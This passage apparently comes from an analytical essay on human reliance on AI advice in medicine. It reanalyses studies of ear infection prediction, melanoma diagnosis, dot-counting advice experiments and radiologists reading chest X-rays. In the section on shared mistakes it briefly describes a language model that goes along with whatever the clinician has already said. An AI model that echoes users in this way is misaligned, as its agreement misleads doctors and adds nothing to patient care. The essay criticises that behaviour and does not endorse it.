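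Like the pathology experiment, this one had no group that answered a second time without AI. Doctors who are wrong and hear nothing to the contrary have little reason to change their minds a few minutes later. If doctors in a group without AI also revised about one wrong answer in 24, the AI's agreement would have made no difference to the outcome. Rosenbacke concedes that these errors would probably have happened without the AI, but elsewhere describes them as a 26% "net accuracy loss", even though the doctors had made nearly all of them before the AI gave its answer.

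The explanations were also unlikely to expose an error that the doctor and the AI shared. An explanation of a wrong prediction gives the AI's reasons for it, and a doctor who reached the same answer will usually find those reasons plausible.

Agreement could still do harm by leading doctors to stop looking. According to Rosenbacke, when the doctors disagreed with the AI about a child, they compared their ranking of the risk factors with the AI's, but all except Doctor D examined the case no further when they agreed. An eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, likewise found that dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when the AI's prediction differed from their own diagnosis. Both findings show that doctors give a case more attention when the AI disagrees with them than when it agrees, but neither shows that agreement makes them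 give it less attention than they would working alone. The doctors in the ear infection study also had nothing further to investigate, since they couldn't look in the child's ear or order a test.

### Four children account for every false confirmation

The sample is small. Eleven doctors took part, but the more important limitation is that the AI was wrong about only four children. All 24 false confirmations involve those four, and two of the children account for 16.

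One of them, patient 5, had a parent who smoked and six siblings, and had not been breastfed. Nine of the eleven doctors predicted recurrent infections, as did the AI, but the child didn't develop them. The prediction seems reasonable given the known risk factors, and doctors' forecasts of illness are bound to be wrong sometimes. More careful thought about the same seven facts might well have led to the same answer.

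If the 24 cases were independent, one revision among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 21%. They aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The experiment shows convincingly that doctors rarely revise an answer the AI has confirmed, since they did so only twice in 59 cases, both kinds combined. It can't establish how often false confirmation happens in medicine, because Rosenbacke fixed the AI's accuracy, one of the main factors in that rate, in advance.

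### The melanoma data

Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024), in *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy*, reanalysed a larger, existing data set of 4,512 diagnoses by 109 clinicians. It came from Chanda and colleagues (2024), who tested an AI that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and gives its reasons in terms dermatologists use, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Clinicians diagnosed the same moles in three phases, at least two weeks apart: alone, with the AI's answer, and with an explanation as well. The AI was right about 80% of the time.

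Rosenbacke's summary is that new false-conflict errors "negated most improvements in True Conflict cases". In other words, the doctors lost most of what they gained from good advice by following bad advice. Wies and colleagues, who had worked on the original study, published the full counts in their reply. Comparing each clinician's first diagnosis with the one made with explained AI gives:

| Case | Number | Diagnosis changed | Share changed | Wrong at the end |
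|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | 853 | 58 | 7% | 58 |
| True conflict | 359 | 199 | 55% | 160 |
| False conflict | 146 | 64 | 44% | 64 |
| False confirmation | 150 | 19 | 13% | 131 |

Clinicians corrected 199 errors in true conflicts and abandoned 64 correct diagnoses in false conflicts. The losses offset about a third of the gains. Rosenbacke's percentages, a gain of 13 points and a loss of 4, give the same proportion.

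Saying "most" is defensible only if one also counts the 58 true-confirmation errors, which Rosenbacke's framework leaves out. With those included, the clinicians lost 122 correct diagnoses and gained 218, so the losses cancelled 56% of the gains. Overall accuracy still rose from 66% to 73%.

Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused the 58 errors. The errors may instead reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings weeks apart, as with the pathologists. The ear infection study, where doctors revised their answers in one sitting, had only one such error in 35 cases. Inconsistency would also explain why clinicians changed wrong agreed diagnoses more often than right ones (13% against 7%), since they probably make more errors and change their minds more often when moles are hard to diagnose. Chanda and colleagues had no group that diagnosed the moles repeatedly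 without AI, so nobody can say how many of the changes in any row the AI caused.

False confirmation accounts for 131 of the 413 final errors here, or 32%. The largest group is the 160 true conflicts in which clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. The claim that false confirmation dominates the errors is therefore wrong for the larger of the two studies.

### Doctors give way about half the time

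By the last step, the Swedish doctors had switched to the AI's answer in 28 of 51 disagreements (55%), and the clinicians in the melanoma study had switched in 263 of 505 (52%). Both results count against the idea that clinicians simply override an AI that contradicts them. The mental health professionals who said they were less inclined to accept conflicting advice may well have meant it, but that is far from saying they would refuse it.

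A third analysis, Victor Rosenbacke's *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), reports the same pattern. It examined 4,905 decisions by dermatologists working alone, with AI and with explained AI. Dermatologists rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it and often did when the AI disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. The analysis is a bachelor's thesis in economics from Lund University, so it deserves less weight than a published study. It also has the same three conditions as the melanoma study, and it isn't a separate replication unless the dermatologists were different people.

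Victor Rosenbacke concludes that clinicians revise their decisions because the AI disagrees with them, not because it is right. The Swedish doctors fit this description when they had only the AI's answer, switching in 29% of true conflicts and 30% of false ones. The clinicians in the melanoma data had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though not much. They switched in 55% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 44% of those where it was wrong, a gap that is probably too large to be chance.

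In the ear infection study, whether doctors changed their answers seems to have depended on how sure they felt. The AI correctly predicted recurrent infections for patients 2 and 9, and most doctors initially disagreed with it about both. They were unsure about patient 2, and by the end all eleven had the right answer. Patient 9 had no family history of ear infections, and Doctor E said a positive answer "feels strange". Only one doctor out of nine changed their answer. The AI was wrong about patient 1, but some doctors were again unsure, and the number with the right answer fell from five to one. Deferring to the AI when unsure is reasonable if doctors' confidence tracks their accuracy, but patient 9 shows that it doesn't always.

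Wies and colleagues' counts for the strongest and weakest clinicians show the same problem on a larger scale. The strongest clinicians are those who beat the AI when working alone, and the weakest are roughly the bottom quarter.

| Clinicians | Disagreements | AI was right | Clinician switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 15 | 39 | 13 (33%) | 19 (49%) |
| Weakest 20 | 128 | 104 (81%) | 58 (45%) |
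| All 109 | 505 | 359 (71%) | 263 (52%) |

The strongest clinicians were right in two-thirds of their disagreements with the AI and switched to its answer in half of them. The weakest were wrong in four-fifths of theirs and switched slightly less often. If clinicians had relied on the AI in proportion to their own chance of being wrong, the strongest would have switched far less often than the weakest.

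This is also where the reply most weakens the reanalysis. Rosenbacke and colleagues claimed that AI helped the weakest clinicians "stamp out" true conflict errors. Wies and colleagues point out that these clinicians still rejected correct advice in 52 of 104 cases (50%), compared with 45% for all clinicians. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 64% because they started with many errors that the AI could correct.

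Wies and colleagues confirm that the strongest clinicians got worse, with wrong diagnoses rising from 26 to 38 out of 205. Part of that decline is probably due to chance, because each clinician diagnosed only about 14 moles per phase, and anyone picked out for a high score on so few moles has probably had some luck, which won't repeat. The same effect makes the strongest group look more reliable in disagreements than it is.

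### Trust ratings that follow the final answer

The clinicians in the melanoma study also rated their trust in each piece of explained advice from 1 to 10. Rosenbacke compared decisions made with high trust (above 8) and low trust (below 4). In true conflicts, clinicians changed their diagnosis in 86% of high-trust cases and 16% of low-trust ones. In false conflicts, the figures were 91% and 6%. When the clinician and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, clinicians instead changed their diagnosis in 2% of high-trust cases and 50% of low-trust ones.

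In all three situations, high trust was associated with a final diagnosis that matched the AI's, and low trust often with one that didn't. Rosenbacke treats trust as the cause and warns that too much of it produces errors. But, as with the police officers' ratings, high trust may mean that the advice matched the answer the person had settled on. Either way, people with high trust followed the AI almost as reliably when it was wrong as when it was right.

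Low trust did little to protect against shared errors. Clinicians who reported low trust abandoned half of the wrong answers they shared with the AI, but also 41% of the right ones. Clinicians working alone were right on only 53% of these harder cases, so some of the changes may again reflect wavering.

### How often both are wrong

To estimate how common false confirmation is, Rosenbacke multiplies two error rates:

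share of cases where both are wrong = (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − doctor's accuracy)

For the ear infections this gives 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, close to the 22% observed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI second opinion*, used simulations to argue that such errors are likely to be pervasive, and the thesis puts them at 5% to 30% of diagnoses. By the formula, a doctor and an AI of equal skill would each have to be wrong 55% of the time to reach 30%. The rate of these shared errors can't exceed the AI's error rate, so an AI that misdiagnoses 3% of patients can falsely confirm at most 3% of diagnoses.

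Even within that limit, the formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. Wies and colleagues claim that this holds in the melanoma study because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's advice. That rules out influence, but the clinicians and the AI can still err on the same difficult moles. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 100 of the 1,508 cases, but both were wrong in 150.

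These correlated errors limit what the AI can correct. The AI misdiagnosed 15% of the moles that clinicians had diagnosed correctly and 29% of those they had got wrong. The overlap was greater among the strongest clinicians, who made 26 errors working alone. The AI gave the same wrong answer in 13 of those cases.

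## Dot-counting experiments: whether agreement shows that an adviser is good

Correlated errors also make it harder for a doctor to judge an AI. A dermatologist who rarely finds out which of her diagnoses were right can't count the AI's mistakes, only how often it agrees with her. If she comes to trust it because it usually agrees, she may be showing confirmation bias or making sensible use of the only evidence she has.

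Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, defend the second possibility, arguing that agreement is a good guide to an adviser's quality as long as the adviser and the person make mistakes independently of each other. They tested this by asking people to judge which of two boxes held more dots.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, and an AI does so with probability *b*. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

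agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 patients, both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 2, so they agree on 74. The AI is right on 18 of the other 26, and the doctor is right on 8.

The doctor doesn't know *b*, but if she knows her own accuracy, she can rearrange the formula to find it:

b = (agreement rate + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

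A clinician who is right 80% of the time and agrees with the AI on 74% of patients can calculate the AI's accuracy as (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.9, without learning the right answer for any patient.

Each extra point of AI accuracy adds 2a − 1 points of agreement, or 0.6 points for this doctor. The main argument for trusting those who agree is that, as long as she is right more than half the time, the better of two AIs will agree with her more often, so she can identify it by counting agreements. If she is right exactly half the time, this method fails, because any AI whose errors are independent of hers will agree with her half the time, however accurate it is. The Swedish doctors who predicted ear infections were right in exactly half of their first diagnoses, so they could have learned almost nothing about the AI's accuracy from how often it agreed with them.

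The calculation also depends on how accurate the doctor thinks she is. If she is right 80% of the time but thinks it is 95%, the same agreement rate gives an estimate of 0.69/0.9, or 77%, for the AI's accuracy. She would conclude that the AI is much worse than she is, when it is better. Overconfidence can therefore make a doctor distrust a good AI even if she has no preference for advice that agrees with her.

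### Lower trust is reasonable, overriding often isn't

Agreement is also evidence that a particular piece of advice is right. When this doctor and the AI agree, the AI is right in 72 cases out of 74, or 97%. When they disagree, it is right in 18 out of 26, or 69%. So if she is asked to rate her trust in each piece of advice, she should rate conflicting advice lower, even though it comes from the same AI. A perfectly rational person would also trust matching advice more, as the mental health professionals and police officers did.

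When the advice conflicts with the doctor's answer, it has a 69% chance of being right. That is lower than the 97% chance when they agree, but more than twice the 31% chance that her own answer is right. Her final accuracy depends on how she settles the 26 disagreements.

| When the AI disagrees, the doctor | Right among 74 agreements | Right among 26 disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
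| Overrides it every time | 72 | 8 | 80% |
| Accepts half of its answers at random | 72 | 13 | 85% |
| Accepts its answer every time | 72 | 18 | 90% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad and the doctor has no other information, she should follow the AI because it is more accurate than she is.

She can beat 90% if she knows when she is likely to be right. Suppose half of her patients are easy cases, where she is right 98% of the time, and half are hard ones, where she is right 62% of the time. Her average is still 80%. If the AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds, she can reach 94% by keeping her own answer on the easy cases and accepting the AI's on the hard ones. This works only if her confidence separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

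### Learning about an adviser without being told the answers

Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment tested whether people can learn how good an adviser is without feedback. The 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and chose the one with more. A typical pair held about 210 and 190 dots, and the computer kept adjusting the difference so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants marked their choice and their confidence on a single scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right". They then heard a recorded opinion from one of four virtual advisers, each with her own face and voice, and marked the scale again. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest got no such feedback.

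Each adviser gave her opinion 100 times. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was "sure", while the other's stated certainty was unrelated to whether she was right. All four made their errors independently of the participant. By the formula, the better advisers would have agreed with a typical participant on about 62% of trials and the worse ones on about 54%, a small difference to notice with four advisers appearing in random order.

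The experimenters measured trust by asking participants to rate the advisers from 1 to 50 on accuracy, trustworthiness and similar qualities. They also measured influence:

influence = average change in confidence after agreement − average change in confidence after disagreement

Influence is closer to reliance than to trust.

Across the two groups, participants trusted the accurate advisers more and were more influenced by them. The same was true of the advisers whose certainty indicated how likely they were to be right. Feedback made no detectable difference to these effects, and Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people can learn about an adviser's reliability without it. The influence scores support this conclusion well, because the effects were statistically significant even among the 23 people without feedback. The trust ratings support it less well, because the effect of accuracy on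 trust in that group fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Groups of 23 are also too small to establish that feedback makes no difference.

### An adviser who agrees against an adviser who is right

When errors are independent, accurate advisers also agree more often, so the first experiment couldn't show whether people valued accuracy or agreement. The second experiment, with 46 participants again split by feedback, separated the two. The computer made each adviser's answer depend on whether the participant's first answer was right. In an average set of ten trials, the participant was right on seven and wrong on three.

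| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right (of 7) | Agrees when participant is wrong (of 3) | Adviser's accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The accurate adviser who agrees less often mostly disagrees when the participant is wrong. The inaccurate adviser who often agrees is like a colleague with the same blind spots. She agrees with 83% of the participant's wrong answers and 79% of the right ones, so her agreement should make the participant very slightly less confident.

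The effect sizes below are generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in trust or influence that each quality of the adviser accounts for.

| Measure | Effect of accuracy | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, with feedback | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Trust, without feedback | None detected | 0.18 |
| Influence, with feedback | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Influence, without feedback | 0.02 | 0.06 |

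Without feedback, then, trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy. The adviser's influence followed both, though agreement more strongly, so people seem to have used the advice a little more wisely than their ratings suggest.

I would not lean hard on that last point.

Without feedback, the effect of accuracy on influence was borderline (p = 0.05). People may also move further when they are unsure, and Pescetelli and Yeung guarded against this only in their third experiment. In the second experiment, the accurate advisers disagreed mostly when the participant was wrong, and so probably unsure. Participants could therefore have moved further for these advisers without having learned anything about them.

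Feedback clearly helped participants base their trust on accuracy, but it did not reliably reduce the effect of agreement. Even participants who got feedback preferred whichever of two equally accurate advisers agreed with them more often. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias as the reason. A simpler explanation is that agreement was easier to keep track of than accuracy. The feedback tone only indicated whether a participant's own final answer was correct, so participants had to work out what that implied about the adviser and remember it separately for four advisers.

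A third experiment held both accuracy and agreement equal and varied only when the advisers agreed. One adviser agreed most when participants were right and confident, another when they were right but unsure. Agreement is more useful to someone who is right but unsure, and participants with feedback did trust the second adviser more than the first. Participants without feedback rated the first adviser highest, though the difference between her and the second was not statistically significant.

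### Three ways to score an adviser

Pescetelli and Yeung built three simple models of how people might be judging advisers. Each computes a running average score for every adviser, and the models differ in what counts as a success.

| Model | Score when the adviser agrees | Score when the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (needs feedback) | 1 if the adviser was right, 0 if not | 1 if the adviser was right, 0 if not |
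| Consensus | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence-weighted agreement | The person's confidence in her own answer | 1 minus that confidence |

If a doctor is 80% sure of a diagnosis and the AI disagrees, the consensus model scores the AI 0, as though her diagnosis were certainly correct, while the confidence model scores it 0.2, the chance that she is wrong.

The consensus score is the agreement rate, which is a problem for any adviser who is better than the person judging. Even a perfect AI would agree with our doctor on only 80% of cases, because she is wrong about the rest. The AI that is right on 90% of cases scores 74%, and if she reads that score as its accuracy, she will think it is worse than she is.

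She can use her confidence to get round this. On her easy cases, where she is right 98% of the time, the AI agrees with her 88% of the time. Since nearly all of her answers there are correct, 88% is close to the AI's true accuracy and well above her own overall 80%. If she assumes that the AI does as well on hard cases, she can conclude that it is better than she is. But the confidence model's running average gives the AI only 70%, because every case she is unsure about pulls the score towards one half. The average is better suited to ranking advisers than to estimating their accuracy.

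When Pescetelli and Yeung ran the models on the data from the second experiment, the confidence model distinguished accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, while the consensus model barely did. Across the three experiments, the confidence model also predicted participants' final confidence better, but only very slightly.

### When the AI shares the doctor's mistakes

Suppose the doctor is still right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, but the AI errs only on patients whom the doctor also misdiagnoses. Out of 100 patients, both are right about 80, both are wrong about 10, and only the AI is right about the other 10. They agree on 90, so the formula's estimate of the AI's accuracy is 0.7/0.6, or about 117%.

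An impossible figure is at least a warning that the AI's errors overlap with the doctor's, because if their errors were independent, the two could not agree on more than 80% of cases in the long run. But she will miss the warning if she overrates herself. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, the formula puts the AI's accuracy at a believable 94%.

In this version the AI is right in all ten disagreements, so every override is a mistake. Accepting all of its advice still gives 90% accuracy, but the doctor and the AI now share ten errors instead of two.

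Now suppose the AI makes exactly the same errors as the doctor. It agrees with her about all 100 patients, which gives it an apparent accuracy of 133%, and anyone who judges advisers by agreement would trust it most. But her final accuracy is 80%, the same as without the AI. A language model that goes along with whatever the clinician has already said comes close to this case. At the other extreme is an AI that makes mistakes only on patients the doctor diagnoses correctly.

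| AI's errors | AI's accuracy | Agreement rate | Apparent accuracy | Shared errors per 100 | Best possible final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the doctor | 80% | 100% | 133% | 20 | 80% |
| All on cases the doctor gets wrong | 90% | 90% | 117% | 10 | 90% |
| Independent | 90% | 74% | 90% | 2 | 98% |
| All on cases the doctor gets right | 90% | 70% | 83% | 0 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the doctor settles every disagreement correctly. The more often one of these AIs agrees with the doctor, the less it could help. Weighting agreement by confidence still ranks the copying AI above the independent one. With the same mix of easy and hard patients, the copying AI scores 80% on the confidence model and the independent one scores 70%.

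Much milder overlap than this can still mislead. In the melanoma counts that Wies and colleagues published, clinicians were right 66% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on 60% of cases, but they agreed on 66.5%. Entering that figure into the formula gives the AI an accuracy of 101%. The calculation pools 109 clinicians, none of whom saw enough moles to do it alone, but it shows how an AI that is wrong about one mole in five could look faultless to people who judge it by agreement. There is evidence that radiologists treat an AI's findings as more independent of their own than they are, so doctors may not correct for the overlap.

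*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared such AIs directly. Its 901 participants guessed people's ages, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Within each comparison the AIs were equally accurate, but some made their errors on questions most people get wrong, some on questions most people get right, and some at random. Participants practised on 25 cases with feedback, then did 25 more without it.

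Participants rated the aids with human-like errors as more accurate and more useful, although all the aids were equally accurate and the practice cases had given participants a chance to see this. They were also more likely to accept such an aid's advice when it contradicted them. There is some reason to do so, because when an AI is more accurate than its user, its contrary advice is more reliable if the two tend to make the same mistakes. In the worked example, the AI is right in 100% of disagreements when its errors all fall on cases the doctor also gets wrong, but in only 67% when they all fall on cases she gets right. However, an AI that shares its user's mistakes also disagrees less often. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that the aids with complementary errors disagreed with people more, had more influence overall and improved people's accuracy slightly more.

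### What changes when people learn the AI's accuracy

The dot experiments used human faces and voices. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked whether people judge software the same way. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The first 20 were cases that people usually feel confident about. The model gave the most popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right in 70% of them for every group. Everyone then received the same advice on ten harder cases. Participants got no feedback at any stage.

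On the hard cases, people who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than people who had seen the least. The difference was moderate and appeared whether the model was right or wrong. The high-agreement group also thought the model was more accurate, although all three versions had the same accuracy.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin this time told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on those cases. The stated accuracy then had a significant effect on reliance, and past agreement no longer did. But among participants told that the model was 80% accurate, those who had seen more agreement still rated it as more competent and reliable, even though they relied on it slightly less, if anything.

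Lu and Yin suggest a reason for this odd reversal: if a model keeps contradicting someone and then turns out to be accurate, she may start to doubt herself. The agreement formula supports the idea, because it works just as well in the other direction:

a = (agreement rate + b − 1) / (2b − 1)

If a doctor learns that the AI is right 90% of the time, and she agrees with it on 74% of cases, she can work out that she is right 80% of the time, again assuming that their errors are independent. This suggests that one reliable figure for an AI's accuracy on local patients could correct a doctor's misjudgements of both the AI and herself.

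Not every experiment has found that agreement raises reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 online workers predict whether defendants would be rearrested. An algorithm matched their answers on nine, five or one of ten hard cases, and the number of matches made little difference to how much they relied on it afterwards. Two features of the design may explain this. The researchers told everyone at the start that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, so participants had less need to judge it for themselves. Participants were also right on only 45% of the hard cases, where, by the formula, agreement is almost no evidence of accuracy, so it was sensible to ignore the agreement.

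Agreement did make participants more confident in their own predictions if they got no feedback. Their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale when the algorithm matched them on five hard cases instead of one. Fogliato and colleagues found no such rise among participants who got feedback. So an AI's agreement can make people more confident in their own judgment without making them more likely to follow its advice. The pathologists who were most confident in the mistakes they shared with the AI fit this pattern.

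A shift in confidence also undermines the confidence-weighted method, because a doctor can't use her confidence to check the AI if some of it came from the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence drifts towards the confidence an AI displays, and that the drift carries over to tasks they later do alone. Feedback during the task reduced the drift.

Conversation may make it even harder to tell whether an adviser is good. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. With feedback, the helpful model persuaded people 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two models as equally persuasive.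 But the questions were very hard. A comparable group of students got only 47% of them right, so people could hardly have used agreement with their own answers to detect even a model that was always wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence against the ability that the dot experiments found.

Most of these participants were lay people, and Lu and Yin warn against assuming that doctors would behave the same way. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) is a partial exception, because it tested dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion as well as more than 1,100 online workers. Participants in the main experiments got no feedback on individual questions. Three features of a case consistently affected how people used the advice: whether it agreed with their first answer, their own confidence, and the confidence of the advice.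 Vodrahalli and colleagues report similar results for the dermatologists overall.

### When clinicians find out who was right

How far this applies to a clinician depends on how often she learns the right answer. Pescetelli and Yeung name health as a field where people rely on advice without immediate feedback, but feedback varies a great deal within medicine. A dermatologist who removes a suspicious mole gets a laboratory report on it. The Swedish doctors' question about ear infections took a year to answer, by which time a doctor may have forgotten what the AI advised. A risk estimate is harder still to check, because a patient staying well neither confirms nor refutes an estimated risk of 20%. With treatment advice, the doctor never learns what would have happened if she had chosen the other treatment.

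Lu and Yin point out that a decision can also prevent people from learning whether it was right, as when a college rejects an applicant and never sees how the applicant would have done. Similarly, if the dermatologist and the AI both call a mole harmless, nobody removes it for a laboratory to examine. If it turns out to be a melanoma, she may hear of it months later or not at all. These false confirmations are therefore among the errors she is least likely to discover.

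Her own overrides distort the record further. Suppose she overrides the AI whenever it disagrees with her. When she suspects melanoma and the AI doesn't, she removes the mole and gets a laboratory result, so she learns of every melanoma in this group that the AI missed. When the AI suspects melanoma and she doesn't, she leaves the mole alone and doesn't find out who was right. She may collect a long list of the AI's misses while the cancers it would have caught for her go unrecorded. Her low opinion of the AI would then be unfair, even though it was based on real laboratory results.

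Partial feedback of this sort may not be enough to correct a shared bias. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated groups of decision-makers who chose their advisers according to trust. In some runs, groups kept a shared bias even though their members learned the right answer after 80% of decisions. A clinician usually can't choose her software so freely, but a hospital can. It would repeat the mistake if it let doctors try several products and bought the one that seemed to agree with them most. A safer trial would follow up a random sample of patients, including those where the doctor and the AI agreed.

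## Radiologists: how much weight an AI's estimate gets

When an AI gives a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can calculate how far a doctor should move towards it, as long as they know how accurate the doctor and the AI each are and how much their evidence overlaps. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this for radiologists reading chest X-rays. They concluded that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as if it were independent of their own. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average.

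### Who read which X-rays

The 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible finding they moved a slider to give a probability, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers showed them the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or central chest.

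| Radiologists | What each one read |
|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions, none of them twice |
| 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient |
| 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

The second and third groups matter most here, because they show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

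The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that Stanford researchers trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the image. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as similar to the commercial products that followed, but it is now seven years old, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how accurate current systems are.

The radiologists had good reason to take the AI seriously. They read about its accuracy, studied 50 example X-rays with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

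### How the researchers set the right answer

Most chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to judge all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if their five probability estimates averaged above 50%. The study defines accuracy as agreement with this panel.

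By this standard, the AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists. It assigned a higher probability to a random patient with a finding than to a random patient without one 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's estimate with a radiologist's own would have raised this to 88%.

The AI's ranking depends on who sets the standard. When the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists. Radiologists tend to score better when the people judging them share their reading habits, so neither figure establishes how good the AI was.

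### No gain in accuracy, and slightly slower

Seeing the AI's estimate cut the average distance between the radiologists' probability and the AI's by about 18%. But their average error, the distance between their probability and the panel's answer (1 for present, 0 for absent), barely changed. It was 0.226 with the X-ray alone and rose by 0.003 (standard error 0.004) with the AI. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI, which added six seconds to two and a half minutes. Paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

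The average is flat because gains and losses cancel out. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its estimate was uncertain. It also helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. Ordinary inconsistency between readings probably explains part of that last pattern, because someone who first reports 2% can hardly go lower on a second reading, with or without an AI.

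The error measure is also flawed because an honest estimate can score worse than a dishonest one. If a patient has a 30% chance of a finding, a reader who reports 30% has an expected error of 0.42, while one who reports 0% has an expected error of 0.30. The panel judged only about 15% of the possible findings to be present, so reporting 0% for everyone would have given an average error of about 0.15, below the radiologists' 0.226. A radiologist who sensibly moves towards an uncertain AI's estimate can therefore appear to be making a mistake. To show that the radiologists had actually made mistakes, the researchers needed to score an ideal reader on the same measure.

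### What an ideal reader would conclude

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio: how many times more often the AI gives this output to patients with the finding than to patients without it. The ideal reader multiplies the two:

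final odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

If a radiologist starts at 20% and the likelihood ratio is 3, the final odds are 0.75, which is a 43% chance. To describe departures from this rule, Agarwal and colleagues put a weight on each source:

final odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^b

An ideal reader has d = 1 and b = 1. If b is smaller than d, the reader gives the AI too little weight relative to her own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect.

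The likelihood ratio for an AI's estimate has to account for what the radiologist already knows. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60% after seeing a worrying shadow. A well-calibrated AI that has examined the same shadow gives 30%. The AI usually gives more than 30% for patients who look that suspicious to her, so its estimate should lower hers. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead, because 30% is double the usual rate.

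The researchers couldn't observe what each radiologist had noticed in an image, so they estimated the ideal answer from data. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's, then compared its predictions with what the same radiologist reported after seeing the AI. This gave 11,420 pairs of estimates from 68 radiologists. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same image to keep ordinary inconsistency between two readings from distorting the weights.

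### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, giving a weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.88 to their own reading. If the two sources really were independent in the example above, a radiologist with those weights would move from 20% to 28%, while the ideal reader would reach 43%.

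A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Any decision she changes is one that the ideal reader would also have changed, so the AI can't make her decisions worse, though it may help less than it should. Treating the AI as independent can move her estimate in the wrong direction, as with the shadow. In the data, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, while the ideal reader would have lowered them.

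To measure the harm, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by comparing how the AI's evidence would look to someone who treated it as independent with how it should look. The figures are changes in average error, so negative numbers are improvements. The last row is an average weighted by the share of readings.

| AI's evidence, if taken as independent | Share of readings | Radiologists | Ideal reader | Model with underweighting only | Model with both errors |
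|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 | +0.023 |
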